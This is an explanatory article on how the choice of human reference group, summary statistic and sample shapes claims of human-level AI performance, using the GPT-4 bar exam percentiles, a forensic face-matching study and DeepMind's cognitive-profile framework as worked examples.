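# Choosing the human reference group for claims of human-level AI performance

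## What a claim of human-level performance compares

A claim of human-level performance states that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task, or a range of tasks, at least as well as people do. "Superhuman" means better than a stated human standard, which can range from the average of a sample of people to every human being. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting such comparisons. They help determine when AI can automate work people now do, and they inform policymakers and the public about risks, because most of us have some intuition for what people can and cannot do.

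People differ widely in skill, so a system can outperform one group and do worse than another. The reference group is the population the system is compared with, and the choice of this group is often the least visible part of a claim of human-level performance.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-level" for accuracy equal to or better than people's, and "human-like" for similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. For example, a pocket calculator is far beyond human level at long division, but it is not human-like because it doesn't make the errors people make.

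### The parts of a claim

*Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's announcement of a language model, contains a typical example. It reports that the model succeeded on 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". This benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures whether a system can operate a desktop computer from screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions. The statement gives the task set, the system and two scores, but not who the people were, how many took part, or how their results produced the 72.4% figure.

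A complete claim of human-level performance has six parts: a task set, a system, a reference group, a sample of people from that group, a summary statistic, and the conditions under which the people and the system worked. Changing any of these can change whether the system counts as human-level.

*OSWorld* (2024) contains 369 Ubuntu tasks, some written for the benchmark and others gathered from forums, tutorials and other benchmarks. A lead of 2.6 percentage points therefore amounts to about ten tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes, compared with about 1.6 hours in its 108-task successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). A lead over people on the original tasks is weak evidence about performance on such longer work.

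Even within one experiment, the result can depend on the task. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) had the same 134 people and the same image-recognition algorithm sort computer-generated nonsense objects into classes throughout. The algorithm was more accurate on the hard trials when five examples of a class were available (79.6% correct, against 71.9% for the people), but the people were far more accurate when only one example was available (70.4%, against 36.7% for the algorithm).

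The system under test is usually a trained model combined with instructions, tools such as web search, and surrounding software, known as a harness, that lets the model act. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. They acknowledge that the model then gets credit for what its harness contributes, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

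A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people, called baseliners, on the same tasks as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues want baseliners to work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Even equal tools can change what a test measures. If both the baseliners and the system may search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test is fair but no longer measures memory.

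Time and motivation are harder to equalise. An algorithm does not tire, as Cowley and colleagues observe, but a person may have lost interest by the fortieth similar image. They limited the number of trials, paid roughly $15 an hour, and reserved a tenth of the trials for attention checks and questions with obvious answers. Without such precautions, a low human baseline may reflect boredom more than inability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore requires developers to report differences between the tests given to the AI system and to people.

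The summary statistic reduces many people's scores to one number, such as the mean, the median or the best score. If five people score 40, 50, 55, 85 and 95 on a test, the mean is 65, the median is 55 and the best score is 95. A system that scores 60 is above the median, but below the mean and far below the best score. A percentile instead shows where the system falls within the whole distribution.

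Some researchers instead take a majority vote, counting the answer that most baseliners gave as the human answer. This tends to raise the baseline above what the individuals achieve. If each of five people has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. A system that scored 80% would then fall below the human baseline despite outscoring each of the five people. In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain from voting is smaller.

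Majority voting also hides disagreement, which is why Ying and colleagues object to using it to make answer keys. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks that allow one correct answer per item, mostly on social and moral judgement, and gave them to 117 paid participants. On average, a participant agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which involves telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A system that scored 90% on that benchmark would mainly have matched the judgement of whoever wrote the key, though it would look superhuman.

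Using the best person as the standard creates a different problem because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Part of the reason is that small samples often miss the top performers. A random sample of ten people has about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the population, compared with 63% for 100 people and 95% for 300. "Better than the best human we tested" therefore means little unless readers know how many people were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats the mean as the default for human scores and requires a brief justification for any other statistic, unless the AI system's score uses the same one.

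### Population and sample

The reference group is a population, such as all licensed physicians in Canada. Researchers almost always test only a sample of it, perhaps forty physicians who answered an email, and infer how the whole population would perform.

The inference can fail because the sample is too small. Cowley and colleagues cite a well-known claim that a program had surpassed human performance at classifying images, which was based on a comparison with a single human annotator. They also found that some of the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a widely used set of language tests, were reported without the number of people tested or the method of recruitment.

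The claim can also fail because the sample is unlike the population. Romero and colleagues complain that human references in AI research usually come from convenience samples, which consist of people who were easy to reach, such as graduate students, collaborators, or workers on online platforms. A larger sample of the same people doesn't correct this. Testing a thousand graduate students gives a very precise estimate of how graduate students perform, but that estimate is no closer to the average adult's performance.

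Even with good sampling, careful researchers disagree about which population to sample. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because, they argue, real-world tasks draw on abilities that people develop in adulthood and through schooling. Romero and colleagues propose the population of the whole world. Nobody can test that population directly, so they start from published results of school assessments and cognitive tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. This gives broad coverage, but it estimates human performance rather than measuring it. The two proposals differ on who should count, not on the facts, and readers can judge that choice only if researchers disclose it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes the necessary questions: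 which humans the AI was compared with, under which conditions, and how the evaluators made the two sides comparable.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

A score is norm-referenced when its meaning comes from how other people score. For example, a student at the 90th percentile on an exam did better than 90% of the candidates, and the same answers could earn a lower percentile against stronger candidates. A score is criterion-referenced when its meaning comes from what the task requires, regardless of how well other people do it. For example, a typing speed of sixty words a minute means the same thing however fast other people type.

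OpenAI's sentence about GPT-5.4 makes both kinds of claim. The 75.0% task completion rate is criterion-referenced, and would remain true if no person had ever tried the tasks. The claim that the model surpassed human performance is norm-referenced, because it depends on which people produced the 72.4% human score. A system may outscore an entire reference group and still be useless for the job if the group does the job badly too. It may also rank below most people and still be good enough, if the task needs only a mediocre performance.

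Criterion-referenced scores have a weakness of their own, which is that they do not compare across fields. Remembering eight two-digit numbers and typing sixty words a minute are both clear achievements, but neither is "more" than the other. Romero and colleagues try to join the two approaches. They first grade each test question by what it demands, and then attach to each grade the share of the world's population that would succeed. If *p* is that share, the level of the question is

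*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where the base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer sits at level 2, and one that only one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability, since ten is only a rule of thumb. The grading says what a system can do, and the logarithm says how unusual that would be in a person. But the second step needs a reference group again, and inherits every difficulty of choosing and sampling one.

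### Five reference groups

Five groups account for most comparisons between AI systems and people.

- An average adult is the mean or median member of a stated adult population, which researchers must sample so as to represent it. The statement matters, because the adults of one country, adults with secondary schooling and all adults alive have different averages.
- A crowdworker is a person paid per task or per hour through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them quickly, and the result is usually a convenience sample.
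- Students in these comparisons are mostly undergraduates and doctoral candidates, often from the researchers' own field. They tend to have more schooling than adults at large and less practice than working professionals.
- A credentialed expert is a person chosen for a degree, a licence or a length of professional experience in the field tested. The credential is evidence of competence across the field, not a measurement of skill at the particular tasks.
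- A top performer is a person at the extreme of measured skill, such as a champion, a record holder or a medallist. The group is easiest to identify where competitions or records exist.

These groups overlap, since a crowdworker can hold a doctorate. *IDRBench* (2025), a benchmark of interdisciplinary research ability, used nine annotators who earned about $18 an hour. They were students, from the fourth undergraduate year to the second year of a PhD, with named areas of expertise such as robotics and machine learning. *UI-Vision* (2025), a benchmark of desktop software use, used 70 annotators from a vendor, all with bachelor's degrees in engineering, computer science or a related discipline. The annotators for both benchmarks prepared test material and did not serve as baseliners, but they show that it is hard to infer expertise from a job title. They could accurately be described as either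 paid annotators or people with technical training.

The groups also overlap in skill. A credential shows that someone once met a standard, but some holders barely met it or have not practised since. A piano teacher with a conservatory diploma may play worse than a gifted amateur without one. Beating a sample of credentialed experts therefore does not guarantee that an AI system would beat every talented person without credentials. Researchers who want to know how skilled their baseliners are have to measure that skill directly.

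### The mixed milestones of the 2017 survey

The word "human" has shifted between these groups for a long time, sometimes within a single study. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them responded. Among other things, the survey listed 32 milestones and asked when each would become feasible for AI. The descriptions set very different standards:

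| Milestone | Whom the machine must match or beat |
|---|---|
| Play a randomly selected computer game after less than ten minutes of play | A human novice |
| Translate most types of text | A person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | A typical human |
| Fold laundry | The median clothing-store employee, in quality and speed |
| Play all Atari games | Professional game testers |
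| Win at Go after only as many games as a top player has played | The best Go players |
| Run five kilometres through city streets on two legs | The fastest human runners |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Nobody; the task alone sets the standard |

Each description is reasonable, and several are exact about conditions as well as people, but a summary that drops this detail can mislead. Grace and colleagues present a selection of the milestones in a figure, and the caption describes every one as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance", even though the selection includes the unskilled translator and the typical human transcriber. Their abstract reports a forecast that AI would "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, but the question was about doing roughly as well as an untrained bilingual. Nothing in the abstract would keep a reader from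 misreading "humans" as professional translators.

The survey's broadest question shows a similar shift. An earlier survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human". Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and noted that the previous definition should produce earlier forecasts because it is easier to meet.

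Some of the standards in the table fit an obvious purpose. A shop owner considering a laundry-folding robot has good reason to compare it with the median employee, who would otherwise fold the clothes, rather than with the world's fastest folder. Someone asking whether machines have reached the limit of human running needs to compare them with the fastest runners. These cases suggest that the purpose of a claim determines whose performance belongs in the comparison. This rule is less obviously right for claims about the economy, science and danger, because their purpose may call for comparison with several groups, or only with groups that nobody has tested.

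## How the choice of people changes the verdict on the same score

When a claim's purpose calls for comparing an AI system with several groups of people, the same score can lead to a different verdict for each group. How much the verdicts differ depends on each group's average score and how much scores vary within the group.

### Percentile standing under a normal curve

Percentile standing is the share of a reference group that a system outscores. If the group's scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve, two numbers are enough to calculate it. They are the mean, *m*, and the standard deviation, *d*, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. A system with a score of *s* outscores the share

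Φ((*s* − *m*) / *d*),

where Φ is the function that gives the proportion of a normal curve lying below a point. The fraction counts how many standard deviations separate the system from the group's mean. At zero the system outscores half the group, at plus one about 84%, and at minus one about 16%.

Here is an invented example, in which three groups take the same 100-point test as an AI system:

| Reference group (invented) | Mean | Standard deviation | Share outscored by a system at 70 | Share outscored by a system at 78 |
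|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50 | 15 | 91% | 97% |
| Students | 62 | 12 | 75% | 91% |
| Experts | 78 | 8 | 16% | 50% |

At 70 points, the system beats nine in ten adults but loses to most experts. The choice of group also changes how impressive an improvement looks. If the system scores eight points higher, it beats only another 6% of adults, because it already beat most of them, but another 34% of experts.

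The spread of the experts' scores also affects the verdict, even when their average stays the same. Suppose the experts still average 78 but their standard deviation doubles to 16. The system at 70 then outscores 31% of them instead of 16%. A wider spread has the opposite effect on a system that scores above the experts' average. At 86 points, it would outscore 69% of them instead of 84%.

The formula is accurate only to the extent that people's scores follow a bell curve. If many people reach the maximum score, or if the group mixes beginners with professionals, counting how many people the system outscored is safer.

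### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and many news outlets repeated the figure. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day licensing exam for new lawyers that many US states use. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer writing tasks based on supplied documents.

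In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the model every part of the exam, and it scored 297, one point below the 298 that OpenAI reported. Pass marks in the states that use the exam range from 260 to 273.

Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the score and the percentile have different origins. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

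February is an unusual month to choose because most new graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took it in February 2021 were repeat takers. On the Illinois charts, the median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July.

February and July bar exam candidates still differ. According to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), 41% of Illinois candidates passed in February 2026 and 71% in July. The separate pass rates for first-time and repeat takers imply that repeaters made up roughly 70% of the February group and 15% of the July group. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026) reports that repeaters were 63% of California's February 2026 candidates, compared with the usual share of about 70%.

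Martínez compared GPT-4's score with the results of four groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. On the written half, a change of reference group takes the model from better than two-thirds of candidates to worse than five-sixths of them. (The figure for people who passed often appears as the 48th percentile, including in Martínez's own abstract. His detailed results give 45th for GPT-4, and 48th for a slightly higher score of 300.)

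### How Martínez estimated the percentiles

The February and July figures come straight from the Illinois charts. No chart exists for first-time takers or for people who passed, so Martínez reconstructed the distribution of their scores.

He started with a published mean of 143.8 for first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean and spread, so he doubled the figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then assumed that the scores follow a normal curve, which left only the standard deviation to find. If a known share of first-time takers falls below a known pass mark, the pass mark must lie a certain number of standard deviations, *z*, from the mean. The standard deviation is therefore

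*d* = (*x* − *m*) / *z*,

where *x* is the pass mark. Martínez took the pass mark and the pass rate from New York, which tests more candidates than any other state. His published percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it ahead of 62% of first-time takers.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve, 31 of every 100 first-time takers fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, but 31 of those are the people who failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. In general, if a system outscores a share *p* of a group, and a share *q* of the group falls below a cut-off that the system clears, its standing among the people who remain is

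(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Removing the lowest scorers from the reference group always lowers a system's percentile, and the drop is largest for a system just above the cut-off. A score of 340 drops only from the 93rd percentile of first-time takers to the 90th percentile of those who passed, while a score of 280 drops from the 41st to the 15th. On the February chart, a score of 280 would have been at the 73rd percentile.

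Several of Martínez's assumptions are weak. He combined a national mean with the pass rate of one state, whose candidates may be stronger or weaker than the country's. This matters little for the total score. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 35, GPT-4 would stand at the 64th percentile of first-time takers and the 49th of those who passed. He also had no data on how widely first-time takers' scores vary on the separate halves of the exam, so he used the spread for all July candidates.

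A more serious problem affects the 15th percentile on the written half. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, half of the 270 pass mark. But candidates need no minimum on either half, so some people write poor essays and still pass because of their multiple-choice scores. Martínez concedes that his assumption is implausible, and argues that errors on the two halves should balance out. On the written half, though, the successful candidates he removed are the ones GPT-4 would have outscored. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, a value chosen here only for illustration, GPT-4's essays would still do poorly, ranking near the 20th percentile of people who passed.

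The essay score itself is also uncertain. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on grades by comparing GPT-4's answers with good answers published by state bars. Official graders receive special training, use a detailed scoring guide and practise on a common set of essays until they grade consistently. The team acknowledges that it couldn't reproduce this process, but says that it graded conservatively and that other lawyers who read samples gave the same or higher marks.

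In the preprint of the same paper, Martínez calculated that if the true written score were nine points lower, a modest error, GPT-4's essays would fall to the 31st percentile of July takers, the 24th of first-time takers and below the 5th of people who passed.

The multiple-choice result is more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part of the test 50 times, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against the original 75.7%. He also found that the score depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with worked examples and a description of the task. That gain moved GPT-4 from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July test takers, and from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of people who passed.

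### The dispute over the 90th percentile

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez first published it. In *Stellar or so-so?* (Reuters, 2023), they stood by their 90th-percentile estimate and called it conservative. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning.

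Neither point answers the objection to the February group. If recent candidates are weaker, GPT-4 should rank higher against both February and July takers, but the gap between those groups would remain. Leaving out some high essay scores affects GPT-4's score, not the group it was compared with.

The researchers' main claim, that GPT-4 passed, is stronger. Passing is criterion-referenced, so 297 points clears every state's pass mark no matter who else takes the exam. Martínez agrees that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass. The final version of the paper by Katz and colleagues also compares GPT-4 with students answering the NCBE's practice questions. GPT-4 beat the students' overall multiple-choice average of 68% and outscored them in five of seven subjects, but did worse in constitutional law and torts.

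The right percentile depends on what the claim is meant to show. For most purposes, Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, because a group that includes repeaters counts some people twice. To compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, he prefers people who passed, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. This is reasonable, since someone who failed the exam usually cannot practise law.

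People who have just passed the bar exam are a different group from practising lawyers. They took it at the end of their studies, often after a preparation course, and no one knows how lawyers with twenty years of experience would score today. Martínez doubts that the exam is a good proxy for legal skill. It tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and lawyers' work doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile is less informative about their ability than it would be on a competitive entrance test.

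Models released since GPT-4 do much better on the multiple-choice half. In March 2026 Descrybe, which sells legal AI software, tested three general-purpose systems on 200 official practice questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 answered 93.5% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe was promoting its own product, which it says got a perfect score, and it could not rule out that the questions were in the systems' training data.

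Extending Martínez's conversion from correct answers to exam points puts even the lowest of these three scores at about the 98th percentile among first-time takers and the 97th among people who passed. This is a rough extrapolation, but it illustrates how the choice between the two groups matters less once a system outscores nearly everyone in both. The choice still matters for tasks on which systems score within the human range.

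Recent results on legal work outside the exam are harder to compare with human performance. Harvey, another legal AI company, reports in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on its own BigLaw Bench, which includes tasks from litigation and business transactions. That score can't be converted to a percentile among lawyers until lawyers do the same tasks.

Reference groups also change over time. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the average multiple-choice exam score among all test-takers fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. Using the spread in Martínez's calculation, a system that scored 142.4 both times would rise from about the 50th percentile to the 54th.

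### Five groups and four algorithms on one face-matching test

The bar exam case compares one model with overlapping groups of candidates, and some of the distributions are estimates. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave the same test to five separate groups of people and four algorithms, which is a rarer design. The algorithms date from 2015 to 2017, so their results are weak evidence about current face recognition, but the comparison between groups is still useful.

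The test consisted of 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people". The algorithms gave each pair a similarity score.

Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and separating the pairs perfectly gives 1.0.

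The five groups differed in training and talent:

- Forensic facial examiners make slow, rigorous comparisons that can serve as evidence in court.
- Facial reviewers have training too, but work faster and less rigorously, often to produce leads for the police.
- Super-recognisers have an exceptional ability to recognise faces and no formal training in it.
- Fingerprint examiners have forensic training in a different specialty.
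- Undergraduates served as a stand-in for the general population.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th percentile of students | Share more accurate than the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | not given |
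| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5%, by definition | about 2%, from a fitted curve |

The algorithms, which Phillips and colleagues call A2015, A2016, A2017a and A2017b, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. These scores fell at the 53rd, 76th, 91st and 98th percentiles of the students' scores. A press release could truthfully have described A2016 as better than three-quarters of ordinary people, no better than the typical fingerprint examiner, or worse than the typical member of every group that specialised in faces. A2017a scored above the median super-recogniser but below the median reviewer. Only A2017b scored above the median in each of the five groups.

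The medians can make the groups look more distinct than they are. The study found no statistically significant difference among the three groups of face specialists, so A2017a's position between super-recognisers and reviewers is weak evidence of a real ranking. A2017b's lead of 0.03 over the median examiner was also small, equivalent to about three of the 96 possible comparisons between the twelve same-person pairs and the eight different-person pairs.

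Accuracy varied widely within each group. At least one member of each of the three specialist groups scored below the median student. Every group except the students also had at least one member with a perfect score, including the fingerprint examiners, who have no professional training in faces. A2017b was more accurate than the median facial examiner, but 20 of the 57 examiners, about a third, were more accurate than A2017b. Someone who read only the medians would wrongly conclude that the machine had overtaken the whole profession.

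The spread of scores within groups can even reverse which of two groups looks harder to match. The median reviewer was more accurate than the median super-recogniser, but a larger share of super-recognisers beat A2017b, the best algorithm: three of 13 (23%), compared with four of 30 reviewers (13%). These numbers are too small to settle which group is harder to match. Comparing the algorithm with the single best member of each group would be even less informative, because the best members of several groups reached the maximum score.

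Phillips and colleagues calculated the student percentiles from a normal curve fitted to 31 scores. The published figures imply a mean of about 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. That puts a perfect score 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the curve implies that nearly 1% of students would score above the maximum. Each student is also more than 3% of the sample, so the data cannot distinguish the 98th percentile from the 99th. A normal curve would fit the examiners worse, because many of them scored close to the maximum, so a direct count of how many beat the algorithm is the better measure.

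The groups worked under different conditions. Facial examiners and reviewers had three months and could use their laboratories' tools. Super-recognisers and fingerprint examiners also had three months and could use whatever image software was on their computers. Students completed the test in a single session, with images of a fixed size. Some of the gap between students and examiners may therefore reflect time and equipment. Examiners should have their usual tools if the question is how they perform in real cases, but if the question is whether they are better at seeing faces, the students should have had the same tools and time.

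The choice of images affected the results too. Phillips and colleagues deliberately selected pairs that earlier algorithms, students or forensic examiners had found difficult. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a pool on which the algorithms of 2006 had failed completely. With ordinary passport photographs, the groups might have differed less, and each algorithm might have placed differently among them. Some members of the team had also developed the two algorithms from 2017, and their university was seeking a patent on parts of them. However, none of the four algorithms had been trained on images from the test's dataset.

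All these comparisons treat people as working alone, but forensic examiners often work together. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four randomly chosen examiners, the median result was a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.96 for A2017b. The algorithm therefore beat the typical examiner but not the typical panel of four. Averaging ten students gave 0.88, still below a typical examiner working alone. Averaging one examiner's ratings with A2017b's scores also gave a median of 1.0, and this combination was more accurate than two examiners together.

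## Average adults

The undergraduates in the face-matching test stood in for the general population. Comparing an AI system with the general population itself means choosing a geographic area, an age range, a minimum level of schooling (if any), and whether to use the mean or the median.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, tests adults' reading and everyday mathematics in its Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares AI with the adults who took the survey. The proposals by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind and by Romero and colleagues draw the boundaries elsewhere:

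| | Territory | Ages | Minimum schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD survey, latest round | 31 countries | 16 to 65 | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not named | Adults, no upper limit | Upper secondary |
| Romero and colleagues | The world | Everyone, including babies | None |

A seventy-year-old carpenter who left school at fifteen counts for Romero and colleagues, but not for the OECD or for Burnell and colleagues.

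Only the OECD has sampled the population it describes. According to Andreas Schleicher, its director for education and skills, the latest round of its survey tested 160,000 adults, who represent 673 million. FE Week's *OECD finds 'significant improvements' in young adults English and maths* reports a 38% response rate in England. If the people who declined read less well, the survey overstates average reading ability. Statisticians can correct for known differences such as age, but it is hard to correct for a dislike of tests.

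### The average person and the average score

On many tests, the typical person's score is far from the mean. Suppose 1,000 adults take a test of 100 specialist questions, each with four possible answers. The 900 who have never studied the field guess and score about 25, while the 100 with training average 85. The mean score is 31, but the median is about 25.

A system that scores 31 therefore equals the mean but outscores about four in five adults. Both "average" and "better than most people" would describe it accurately. On easy tasks, the mean falls below the median instead, because most people do well and a few fail badly.

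The median is better for claims about a typical person, and the mean is better for claims about totals, such as how many forms a thousand clerks would fill in correctly.

### DeepMind's sample and profile

Burnell and colleagues want to describe an AI system by a profile instead of a single score. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

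Evaluators would give the system and a large sample of people the same tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that the answers could not be in any system's training data. They would combine each participant's results into one score per faculty and report the share of the sample that the system outscores. A system might score at the 95th percentile in memory and the 30th in attention.

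Everyone in the sample would have completed at least upper secondary schooling (roughly an American high-school diploma), the minimum mentioned earlier, because real-world tasks draw on abilities that schooling develops. Schools teach reading and arithmetic, and a knowledge test would look odd if many of the people taking it had never had the chance to learn the material. It is less clear why a diploma should matter for locating a sound or noticing that a traffic light has changed. People without a diploma also deal with real-world situations every day, often in demanding jobs.

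The secondary-schooling requirement excludes everyone who left school early, whether through poverty, illness, migration or choice. Where secondary schooling expanded recently, it excludes mainly older people, and where secondary schooling is still scarce, it can exclude most adults. Because it selects people by schooling rather than skill, it leaves out skilled people such as a gifted mechanic who left school at fifteen, and it includes graduates who have hardly read since.

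On average, though, the floor raises the standard. According to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, 25-to-34-year-olds outscore 45-to-54-year-olds in literacy by 15 points on a 500-point scale, and education makes a bigger difference than age. If a floor removed a fifth of adults, all of whom scored below a system at the 50th percentile of all adults, that system would fall to about the 38th percentile of the remaining adults, by the conversion used earlier for people who passed the bar exam.

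Evaluators can test adults of every educational level and report the profile with and without a minimum education requirement. Readers can then see how much the requirement matters for each cognitive faculty, and evaluators don't have to decide beforehand whether to impose it.

### What it takes to beat the median on all ten

One example profile in the DeepMind framework describes a system that scores above the sample's median on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues present this profile as an illustration, not as a pass mark for general intelligence. It is an obvious candidate for a pass mark, but it sets a much higher standard than "average" suggests.

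By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent of one another, the share of people above the median on all of them would be

(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024.

In reality people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so more would pass. The following figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has the same correlation. The correlations are illustrative:

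| Correlation between faculties | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.1% |
| 0.3 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | about 9% |
| 0.8 | about 23% |
| 1 | 50% |

Unless the faculties are really one ability under ten names, most people fail.

By the same arithmetic, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore half the sample on each one, but only 9% of people on all ten if the correlation between faculties is 0.5. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it does not mean the system could replace half the people in the sample without any loss.

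Their most demanding example, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, is safer. At most 1% of people can beat such a system on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten.

A buyer who wants a general replacement for human workers may reasonably ask for the high standard of at least median ability in every area. A person with poor spatial skills can avoid jobs that need them, but companies sell one AI system for thousands of purposes.

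Requiring a system to match the median adult in every faculty is too strict a test of human-like generality. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But most people in their sample would fall below the median in at least one, and a person at the 40th percentile for attention can still do ordinary work. Even a cut-off at the 10th percentile of every faculty would fail about 65% of people if the faculties were independent, though fewer in practice.

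Measurement error makes the standard even harder to verify. If a test battery gave the correct result for each of the ten faculties 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, all ten results would be correct only about 60% of the time.

Nobody can yet fill in the table above with real correlations for all ten faculties, because that requires the same people to take every test. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CogBattery*, which gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 openly downloadable language models. No group of people had done all 13 tasks, so they compared the models with different people on different tasks.

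They also found reason to doubt that a faculty is a natural unit for AI. They grouped the 13 tasks by five faculties, such as working memory and metacognition, and checked whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group helped predict its scores on the rest. These groups were not reliably better for prediction than random groups of the same size.

In one study, models repeated nine digits in order correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. They repeated three digits backwards correctly 61% of the time, against 96% for people. A single memory score would place these models above or below the average person depending on how many questions of each type it included. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial systems and could still see the digits when they answered, so the results don't measure the memory of current AI. They are better evidence that a model can score above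 people on one test of a faculty and below them on another.

### The whole world as a reference group

Romero and colleagues use all of humanity as the reference group, which avoids choosing between countries or school certificates. The level of a question on their logarithmic scale depends on *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. Finding *p* is difficult, so they begin with questions for which they know how a tested group performed. In one question from PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his pace, and 19% of the sample succeeded. The researchers give a language model the question, a description of the pupils and the 19% figure, and ask it to estimate what percentage of the whole world would succeed under similar exam conditions, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting,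 health and cognitive decline.

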